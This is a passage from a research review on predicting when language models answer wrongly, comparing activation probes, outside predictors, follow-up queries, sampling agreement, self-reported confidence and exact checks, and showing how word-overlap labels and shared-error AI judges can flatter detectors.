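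So if each model's activations predict its own failures better than an outside model's do, that suggests at least one model has a private signal, but it doesn't prove they all do. The handicap arises only if the outside model's activations contain information about that model in particular. If the models had strong private signals about their mathematics, the handicap should have produced a gap there too, but there was none.

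Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are harder questions on which activations behave unusually. They reply that this should hurt all the probes equally, but the outside probes got much worse while the models' own probes kept an advantage. Their reply doesn't address the handicap, which would also hurt the outside probes more.

The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15 onwards. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving facts, which happens partway through the network, but it doesn't show which model's retrieval is responsible. The researchers also stripped each question down to its names and nouns and gave the subject model only those. On the three factual datasets, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance, so a correctness probe is probably detecting, in large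 part, how familiar the model is with the things a question mentions.

A more direct test would be to train one probe on the outside model's activations and another on both models' activations, then compare the probes on all the questions. If adding the subject's activations improved the predictions, they would contain information that the outside model's did not. Agreement between the models would not mask this difference, and neither probe would be at a disadvantage.

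In the mathematics experiment, the probes read activations at the end of the question, before the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Those activations may contain no usable sign of an error the model later makes halfway through a long calculation. The experiment therefore shows only that no private signal was detectable before the reasoning began, and a probe applied later might still find one.

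### Forecasting one model's activations from another's

Another experiment suggests that much of what a model computes before it answers is available to other models. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained networks to predict an answer's average activations from the prompt's activations. They sampled four answers to each prompt because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

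With 500,000 training prompts, their forecasts for Qwen3.5-9B explained most of the variation between new chat prompts (R² of about 0.87). When the researchers replaced that model's activations on the prompt with those of Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, the forecasts were only slightly worse. The older model's activations also worked nearly as well for Gemma 4 12B, which comes from another company and splits text into tokens differently.

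Even with an R² of 0.87, the unexplained variance could easily contain a private signal about correctness, so one model's activations may not predict another's mistakes equally well. The average activation over a whole answer probably depends mostly on the answer's subject, language and format, all of which follow from the prompt. Whether the answer names the right drug could affect only a tiny part of that average. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that activations are private just because they come from inside a model.

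### Two answers to the same question

Comparing two attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant. If a model samples one right answer and one wrong answer, a predictor that uses only the question cannot distinguish the two attempts.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter *looped* model, which sends each token through the same 48 layers four times. In each task, an artificial logic puzzle, the model had to decide from a list of facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and Kirin excluded attempts in which the model had already stated an answer by then.

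That exclusion matters because in an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything up to the line headed "final answer". Kirin found that 56% of those answers had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning. The probe could therefore have been detecting a finished answer, as could any probe that reads a partly written solution.

How informative the activations look depends on the strength of the text reader. They look very informative compared with the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. On the first set of puzzles, when attempts at different questions were compared, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.515.

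| What the predictor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Text, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model | 0.552 |
| Text, using weighted word counts | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and number of steps in the proof | 0.686 |
| Activations | 0.758 |
| Text, using DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong text classifier | 0.770 |

Kirin trained two neural text readers, Qwen and DeBERTa, on the same task as the probe. DeBERTa did as well as the probe using only the visible text. A comparison with Qwen alone would have suggested that the activations contained a lot of information that the text did not.

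The tie depends partly on the labels, because the model sometimes kept writing after its first answer and gave a second. When Kirin graded the first answer instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. The first set also had only 45 wrong answers in the test.

A second test, on 1,164 harder puzzles, used only first answers and included the question's difficulty in the baseline. The baseline scored 0.681, and the activations alone scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero.

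Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. The probe gave the right attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Difficulty can't explain this result, so the probe was picking up something about the individual attempt.

But the visible text also contained this signal. A classifier that used only weighted word counts from the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. Kirin also found that the wrong attempt usually reached its answer sooner. The probe was right 76% of the time in pairs where this happened, but only 52% of the time in the others, which is about the same as guessing. The signal may indicate little more than that the model is reaching its answer quickly.

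It may not generalize either. On grade-school mathematics problems, the probe picked the right attempt in 53% of pairs, and in 57% on a related version of the model. Both confidence intervals included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Given these results, a well-trained text reader is the first thing to try for a hospital that can already see the chatbot's reasoning.

### Separating correctness from the knowledge cutoff

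A probe can also use dates as a shortcut. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training data ends. If a test combines easy questions about earlier events with questions about events after the cutoff, the model will get most of the earlier ones right and most of the later ones wrong. A probe can then score well by detecting that a question mentions a recent year.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions designed to break the link between a question's date and whether the model answers correctly. The set includes 153 questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answers were probably in the training data, but small models usually get them wrong, so an old date no longer implies a correct answer.

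Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines that used only the question. The baseline with the most information also used the question's topic and whether it was well known, obscure or recent. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness more accurately than the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 points on those from before the cutoff, but it was 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions alone. These differences are all within the variation between test runs. Kazei notes that taking the best of 29 layers slightly favours the probe.

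Refusals were easier to predict from activations than correctness was. When Qwen failed to give a correct answer, the probe predicted whether it would admit that it didn't know or make something up 7.4 points more accurately than the best question-only baseline. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain was 16.3 points. Kazei explains that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its activations must encode that decision before it writes the first word. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it.

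An experiment that changed the activations supported this explanation. Just before Qwen began to answer, Kazei pushed its activations in the direction the probe associated with refusal. With a moderately strong push, 97% of the answers that would have been wrong opened with a typical refusal phrase, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% were refusals, because the model often went on to give an answer. Pushing along the direction associated with correctness had no comparable effect.

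Activations may therefore be worth using to predict refusals even when they aren't worth using to predict correctness. But the made-up answers are the dangerous ones for the hospital, and a probe that separates them from refusals still can't separate them from correct answers.

Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, activations improved the prediction of its correctness by about 25 percentage points over the best question-only baseline, compared with 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 6 points. Refusals don't explain it either, because most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left them out. About four-fifths of the advantage also remained when Kazei trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another.

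Kazei points to a possible cause in Llama's training. Meta, which makes Llama, included a stage that identified questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and taught it to refuse them. The published accounts of Qwen's and Gemma's training describe nothing similar. With so few model families, this is only a guess. If it is right, the value of activations depends on how the developer trained the model, and a hospital couldn't rely on results from a different chatbot.

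Llama's 25-point advantage may not all come from privileged knowledge, because Kazei's question-only baselines used word counts and simple text features. Ashuach and colleagues tested a larger Llama on TriviaQA, where Kazei had also found an advantage of more than 20 points for the smaller one. On the full test set, the larger Llama's own activations were no better than other large models' activations at predicting whether its answers were correct. Some of the advantage Kazei measured could therefore come from information about the question that the baselines missed, such as which people are famous. Using Qwen's and Gemma's activations to predict the smaller Llama's correctness on PopQA would show how much of the advantage is specific to Llama.

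## What does reading the model's answer add?

Unlike a predictor that reads only the question, one that reads the chatbot's draft can compare the draft with its own knowledge of medicine and check the wording for signs that the answer may be wrong.

### From the question to the full response

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured these gains by training the same kind of predictor on progressively more of the output of its subject, Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but the subject answered in its own words, often with a paragraph of explanation. A judge model marked each response against the answer key.

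The predictor was another small language model, Qwen3-8B. Its prompt ended with the question of whether the response was correct, and the probability it gave to the word "yes" was its estimate. The researchers trained it to fit that probability to the marks on about 10,000 responses, then tested it on about 3,500 others. They trained a specific predictor on Llama's responses alone and a general one on the responses of eight models, with each model's name in the prompt.

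| What the predictor reads | Specific: accuracy | Specific: AUROC | General: accuracy | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

A predictor that sees only the question is an assessor, and Xiao and colleagues attribute its success to the subject model's record on similar questions. They describe the general predictor's 72.0% accuracy as 22 points above random, but random here means a coin toss. Always predicting "right" would be correct as often as Llama is, which is probably well over half the time.

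Adding the model's answer letter to the input raised accuracy by 4.1 points for the specific predictor and 6.9 for the general one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to the predictor's own knowledge. If Llama chose B and the predictor has learned enough law or chemistry to favour C, the predictor can lower its estimate that Llama is right.

Reading the full response added another 4.7 points for the specific predictor and 3.1 for the general one. The researchers attribute these gains to phrasing. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" may be less reliable than a plain "4", and a predictor can learn this from how past answers were marked.

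These explanations are plausible, but the three sources overlap. A full response also contains reasoning, which often ran to more than 1,000 tokens on mathematics questions. A predictor that spots a wrong step in that reasoning is using its knowledge of mathematics, not the phrasing. The answer letter could also reveal a habit that is part of the subject's record, such as choosing A when guessing. The table shows how much each addition helped this predictor, but not exactly why.

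The general predictor did better partly because it had more training data, the responses of eight models. When both predictors trained until they stopped improving, the specific one reached 82.2% accuracy and the general one 84.5%. The general predictor was also 80.0% accurate on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training, compared with 78.7% for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own responses.

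Xiao and colleagues then retrained the general predictor without the subject's name. They used the version that reads only the answer letter, because the style of a full response can reveal which model wrote it. Accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the name did little to help the predictor rank answers. Even without the name, the general predictor beat the specific one, so most of its success on these exam questions didn't depend on the model's identity. The researchers caution that the name may matter more on questions where the predictor has less knowledge.

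### Is a model the best judge of its own answers?

Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are similar in size and shape, so Xiao and colleagues trained each to predict both its own correctness and the other's. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and a predictor that always predicted "right" would have scored about the same. AUROC is more informative because a constant guess scores only 0.5.

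| Subject | Predictor | AUROC from the question | AUROC with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Llama still had no advantage in predicting itself from the question alone. Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting both models, so it may just be the better predictor. As in *Masked by Consensus*, shared successes could be hiding a small private signal.

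The difference between the predictors was much larger once they could read the response. Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's responses far more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen also gained more from reading Llama's responses than from reading its own. This makes sense because Qwen's errors are mostly on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

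The same pattern appeared within the Gemma 3 family. The smallest model tested judged its own responses with 68.7% accuracy, while the largest judged them with 83.1% accuracy. A hospital choosing a system to read the chatbot's drafts should therefore look for one that is good at pharmacology, even if it has nothing else in common with the chatbot.

### A new set of questions

A predictor that reads the response can still give poorly calibrated probabilities on unfamiliar material. Xiao and colleagues tested their general predictor, which was trained on MMLU, on TriviaQA. It ranked responses as well as a specific predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023.

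A hospital using its 0.8 rule could therefore release far more errors than it intended. To fix this, the researchers needed only 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked responses, to learn how the stated probabilities should map onto observed frequencies. Calibration error fell to 0.031, and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as the specific predictor's.

They also tried a method that needs no training. For each new response, they found the five most similar past questions and put them in the predictor's prompt, together with the subject's responses and marks. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor and Gemma3-27B as the subject, this raised accuracy from 80.7% to 83.3%. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve with the examples, so the method seems to need a fairly capable predictor.

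### Asking the model follow-up questions

Another way to use an answer is to question the model about it. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked a model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after it answered, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each question and trained a linear classifier to predict correctness from these probabilities. This method doesn't need access to activations. If the supplier doesn't reveal probabilities, a user can estimate them by asking each question several times.

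The results varied greatly between subjects. The table gives AUROCs on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Subject | Activations | One question about confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | not available | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | not available | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

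For Llama, the follow-up questions did far better than a linear classifier on the model's activations. For the two OpenAI models, the follow-up questions were no better than much simpler signals, though they did help on mathematics and programming problems, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.79. On a hate-speech dataset, however, activations did better than the follow-up questions, scoring 1.00 against 0.79 for Llama 3 70B.

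It is safer to treat the replies as measurements of the model's state than as honest reports of how it judges its answer. In another experiment, Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated pieces of text. The probability of "yes" after these still helped to predict correctness, though generally less well.

Those measurements also identify the model. A classifier trained on them distinguished GPT-4o mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998. It also detected whether a Llama model was running at full numerical precision or in a compressed form that is cheaper to run. The hospital could use follow-up questions to catch a supplier that switched chatbots without notice.

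### Asking the same question again

If the hospital asks the chatbot the warfarin question ten times and gets ten different answers, at most one can be right. Ten identical answers are harder to interpret, because repeated sampling measures how much the answers vary and so can't detect an error that the chatbot makes every time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how common such errors can be. It pools 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computing course drew from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 that matched the most common answer. In every comparison, the rank correlation between agreement and whether that answer was right was positive but below 0.6.

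On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases and 52% of all cases, so refusing the other 23% would have achieved very little. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% when agreement was at least 80%.

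The course members hadn't recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the experiment with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but were no more accurate. Both models are now old. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, but its remaining errors could be just as consistent.

Reasoning before answering can make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights. Each model answered each problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would match:

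C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If five wrong answers include one value three times and two other values once each, C is 6/20, or 0.3. If all five are the same, C is 1.

Turning on reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the number of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7. The hospital would see fewer errors from a reasoning chatbot, but a larger share of those errors could pass an agreement check.

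Althoubi also describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues that separated the two kinds of error. When a model's wrong answers varied, a measure of how much its samples differed in meaning detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.88. When all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

### A second model's surprise

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a second model the question and the subject's answer, and measure how unlikely the second model finds that answer. The second model writes nothing, and the method uses no correctness labels. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives token t a probability of pₜ, its surprise is

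exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a surprise of 1.2. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, because the subject named the wrong drug, the surprise is 5.2.

On MMLU, the second model's surprise at the subject's answer had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models. The subject's own entropy, a measure of how uncertain it was about each word it wrote, scored 0.59. The second model's surprise did better because it flagged the subject's confident errors when the second model didn't share them. It was of little use when both models were wrong.

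Gorbett and Jana also compared the signal with two other ways of using the second model. These AUROCs are for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points.

| How the second model is used | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Measure its surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Have it answer too, and compare | 0.76 | 0.90 |

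Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct was almost useless on MMLU, but the probability it assigned to that answer was informative. Xiao and colleagues got much better results from a similar yes-or-no question after training on responses marked correct or incorrect, so a model may contain information about correctness before training makes its yes-or-no answers reliable.

The last row suggests that surprise is useful as a sign of whether the model reading the answer would have answered differently. On a multiple-choice question, a model that finds "B" unlikely usually favours another letter, so its surprise is nearly the same as giving its own answer. On a mathematics problem, it would have to do the working to reach its own answer, and reading the subject's solution is a poor substitute for that.

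The second model was at least as accurate as the subject in every pair, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In one pair whose accuracies on trivia questions differed by only a point, the AUROC was 0.42. Surprise can also be high for a correct answer because of its wording. If the second model gives "acetaminophen" a high probability, it may give a low one to "paracetamol", which is the same drug.

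### What a model says about its own confidence

The easiest option is to ask the model whether it can answer the question. Moran and Whiting (2026) did this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* with 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, on six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model replied yes or no, and the researchers compared its replies with its results.

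On factual questions, the models' replies mostly followed a single shared scale of difficulty, but the models differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. Two models could therefore give different replies without either having special information about itself.

To look for such information, Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs. Suppose chatbot A says it can answer a question and chatbot B says it can't. If these replies reflect the models' own abilities, A should be right and B wrong more often than the reverse. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation averaged only 0.037 on a set of general-knowledge questions and vanished when they compared models of similar accuracy.

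The average of all the models' replies often predicted one model's success better than that model's own confidence did, even after the researchers had asked the model 20 times. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the group's average had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the figures were 0.75 and 0.62. On MMLU, the two predicted GPT-4o's success equally well.

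Even the shared scale was a weak guide on the questions where the models agreed less, which is where it was most needed. On the general-knowledge questions, the models' collective difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty. The correlation fell to 0.23 once the researchers removed the questions that nearly all the models agreed on.

A yes-or-no reply is a crude measurement, so these results don't rule out a finer private signal. The text a model writes before its reply can contain more information. For GPT-4o on MMLU, a simple classifier that used the question and counts of features in this text, such as hedging words, had an AUROC of 0.71. The same kind of classifier scored 0.64 from the question alone, and GPT-4o's own replies scored 0.63.

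Confidence reported after answering can be much more useful than confidence reported before. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, Llama 3 70B's confidence on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.56 before it answered and 0.80 afterwards.

### When predicting means solving

Mathematics seemed to be an exception in Moran and Whiting's results, because differences in confidence predicted which of two models would succeed even when their overall accuracy was similar. But this happened almost entirely when one model had been trained to reason at length and the other hadn't. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first and based their reply on how the attempt went.

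Some researchers try to prevent this with instructions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) shows a model a programming problem, tells it not to solve it, and asks only for a percentage. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar instruction before the attempt and asks about confidence afterwards in a separate prompt. An instruction may not be enough for a model that reasons before replying, so limiting how much it can write is more dependable. Even with that limit, the network can still work out the answer to an easy question while reading it.

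A confidence estimate made after a full attempt isn't really anticipative, because the chatbot has already done the work that a forecast could have saved. The hospital might as well keep the attempt and judge it.

Such an estimate is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. Song and colleagues compare a similar case to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can correctly report that they have a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the reading. Similarly, an outsider could have the chatbot attempt the problem, read the attempt and make the same forecast using about as much computation.

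An outside predictor can also end up answering the question itself. A capable language model that receives only the patient's question may work out the correct answer and, because this took several difficult steps, predict that the chatbot will probably fail. Its own answer could then replace the chatbot's. Restricting what a predictor may read therefore doesn't separate predicting from answering. A developer who wants to keep them separate also has to limit how much the predictor may compute, for instance by requiring an estimate with no written reasoning.

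### Answers that can be checked exactly

For some tasks, the answer contains everything needed to judge it. If a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers. Finding the factors is harder than checking them, and the check doesn't depend on who found them.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, extends this to proofs. Someone states a theorem and writes a proof in Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. The checker needs no information about the model that wrote the proof, such as whether the model usually fails at geometry, sounded unsure or gave a different proof on its second attempt.

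Let c be the correctness label, q the theorem and r the proof. The checker determines whether P(c = 1 | q, r) is 0 or 1, and after that the model's name, record and activations can't improve the prediction. They are still useful before the proof exists, when someone has to decide whether to run the model.

The check covers only what the author wrote in Lean. If a model changes a question's meaning while translating it from English, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. A check can also cover only part of a medical answer. If a chatbot says that a child who weighs 20 kilograms needs 300 milligrams of a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram, a calculator can confirm the multiplication but not that 15 milligrams per kilogram is the right dose.

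Most of the hospital's questions are like the second part of that example, and judging the draft takes knowledge of pharmacology. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts marked 1,200 responses to business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, AI judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered themselves.

A judge can do much better when it has evidence to consult. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen-8B judged answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions. It was right 44% of the time using only its own knowledge and 88% of the time with retrieved evidence. The gains were smaller when the answers came from Llama-70B, a much larger model, ranging from 11 to 16 percentage points across the four judges tested. The hospital could likewise give its predictor the relevant page of a drug database.

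Sometimes there is no such page. If a patient asks about a drug approved last week, the predictor may have no basis for judging whether the draft is right. But if the chatbot has often been wrong about new drugs, the predictor can still send the question to the nurse based on that record, without identifying an error in the draft.

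## How can flawed correctness labels flatter a predictor that reads answers?

Developers test a failure predictor by comparing its estimates with correctness labels, which can be wrong. Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand is expensive, so developers often use a program that counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, or ask a language model to judge them. If the marking method and the predictor both respond to the same surface feature, such as an answer's length, the predictor can score well without detecting any errors.

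The predictor reads only what it will have when deployed, so this isn't leakage. The problem is hard to spot because length and phrasing can be real signs of error.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how wrong labels change a predictor's AUROC. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the predictor's scores, their result simplifies to

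measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score 0.71. Every predictor's margin over chance shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the best one still ranks first. But if the marking errors are related to the scores, the distortion differs between predictors, and a worse one can rank above a better one.

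### A rule that penalises long answers

ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both an answer and its reference. If this sequence makes up a fraction p of the answer and a fraction r of the reference, the score is 2pr/(p + r). Developers often count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

When the reference is a single word, a right answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1). Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and the reference is "No". The answer "No" scores 1. "No, taking them together raises your risk of bleeding" is more helpful, but it has nine words, so it scores 0.2 and the program marks it wrong. Any right answer longer than five words also gets marked wrong.

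Suppose the chatbot answers 100 such questions and gets 60 right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are longer than five words, so length doesn't help predict correctness. The program marks the 30 short right answers as right and the other 70 as wrong.

| Predictor | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with word-overlap labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Detects errors, ignores length | 0.80 | 0.67 |

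The useless predictor scores better because every answer marked right is short, and 50 of the 70 marked wrong are long. If the hospital chose it and released only the 50 short answers, 20 of them would be wrong, which is the same 40% error rate as releasing everything.

A predictor can behave like this without counting words. One common confidence score is the probability the model gave to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35.

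Features other than length can also cause the problem. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual wording could be one, because an uncommon word for the right answer can lower both the model's confidence and the answer's overlap with the reference.

### The Illusion of Progress

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much ROUGE had inflated the scores of published methods for detecting wrong answers. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered questions from three datasets. The researchers marked every answer both with ROUGE-L at the 0.3 threshold and with GPT-4o mini, which compared the answer with the reference.

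The two methods gave the models very different accuracy scores. On NQ-Open, a version of the Natural Questions set, Mistral got 7.8% right according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the AI judge. The most frequent cause of disagreement was ROUGE's penalty for long answers. For example, when the reference for the date of *Pride and Prejudice* was "1813", a correct 12-word sentence scored only 0.15. ROUGE also gave a high score to the wrong answer "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes".

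Three people then marked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 74% of the AI judge's "wrong" marks but only 40% of ROUGE's. The researchers had picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers. The AI judge also makes many mistakes on difficult cases.

The table gives average AUROCs for detecting Mistral's errors on the three datasets, with no example answers in the prompt. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how spread out ten sampled answers are after they are grouped by meaning. EigenScore measures how much the activations differ between sampled answers.

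| Detector | ROUGE labels | AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With ROUGE labels, counting words beat every more elaborate method. The paper highlights a 45.9% drop for perplexity on NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is calculated from the lower score. Measured from the starting score, as is usual, the drop is 31%.

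The inflation was much smaller for Llama. Its average AUROC for perplexity even rose slightly under the better labels, from 0.715 to 0.725. ROUGE mislabelled fewer of Llama's answers, which probably explains the difference.

Length remained a fairly good predictor under the AI judge's labels. When the models first saw five examples of short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, ahead of EigenScore at 0.694 and behind semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama it scored 0.721, behind all three elaborate methods in the table. So some methods were little better than answer length, but semantic entropy did improve on it.

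Bad labels can mislead people developing new methods. The researchers adapted effective rank, a measure of how varied a model's activations are, as a possible error detector. On NQ-Open, its AUROC for Mistral was 0.925 with ROUGE labels but 0.678 with the judge's labels. They reported the detector as a negative result.

Santilli and colleagues found the same problem with other marking methods. They compared seven ways of marking answers, using four models, four datasets and eight confidence methods. Answer length did well when the marks came from word overlap or from comparing embeddings, but ranked last with AI judges. They also had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the AI judges matched the human marks most closely.

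### When longer answers really are worse

The length of an answer can also predict real errors. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage of an answer that the supplied documents did not support. For Llama-2-13B, an older open model, the share of answers with at least one such passage rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest.

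Longer answers are more likely to be wrong partly because a single error makes the whole answer wrong. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing an error, an answer of five sentences has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and an answer of 20 sentences has a 64% chance.

A hospital could reasonably send long replies to the nurse for this reason. But a developer testing whether a predictor can find errors should compare answers of similar length. On Llama-2-13B's answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 confidence measures that Agnimo and colleagues tested. Within each fifth of the answers, grouped by length, its AUROC averaged only 0.54 to 0.57.

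Most of the confidence measures did not simply track length. For Mistral-7B, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every length quintile, but it fell to chance or below for both Llama models. A measure based on attention patterns improved from 0.50 to 0.77 as length increased for Llama-2-13B, but did not improve for Mistral. The researchers found no recurring dependence on length, so the strong correlations in *The Illusion of Progress* may not apply to other tasks.

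Some of answer length's apparent value for predicting errors can come from the mix of questions in a test. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.782 overall. The AUROC was 0.789 on questions that needed clinical reasoning but 0.449, slightly worse than chance, on narrowly targeted questions about an image.

Sometimes the test answers create the pattern, even if every label is right. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined a financial dataset that pairs a faithful answer to each question with a made-up one. The made-up answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No made-up answer was shorter than 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 words or fewer. A predictor could therefore identify half of the faithful answers by word count alone, without mistaking any made-up answer for a faithful one.

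Matching the lengths of right and wrong answers before the test removes this shortcut. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) sorted answers into bands by length and kept matched numbers of right and wrong answers from each band. A predictor that used only length then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53, so any higher score had to come from something other than length.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

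An AI judge is less sensitive to length than ROUGE, but it may make the same factual errors as the predictor. Suppose the chatbot writes 100 replies, of which 70 are right, and the hospital uses one language model as both predictor and judge. The model flags 20 of the 30 wrong replies and labels the other ten correct.

The predictor has a perfect AUROC of 1 against the judge's labels. Its true AUROC is 0.83, and ten of the 80 replies it accepts are wrong. A pharmacist who rejected exactly the 30 wrong replies would score only 0.94 against the same labels, because ten of those rejections would count as false alarms.

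Using two different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

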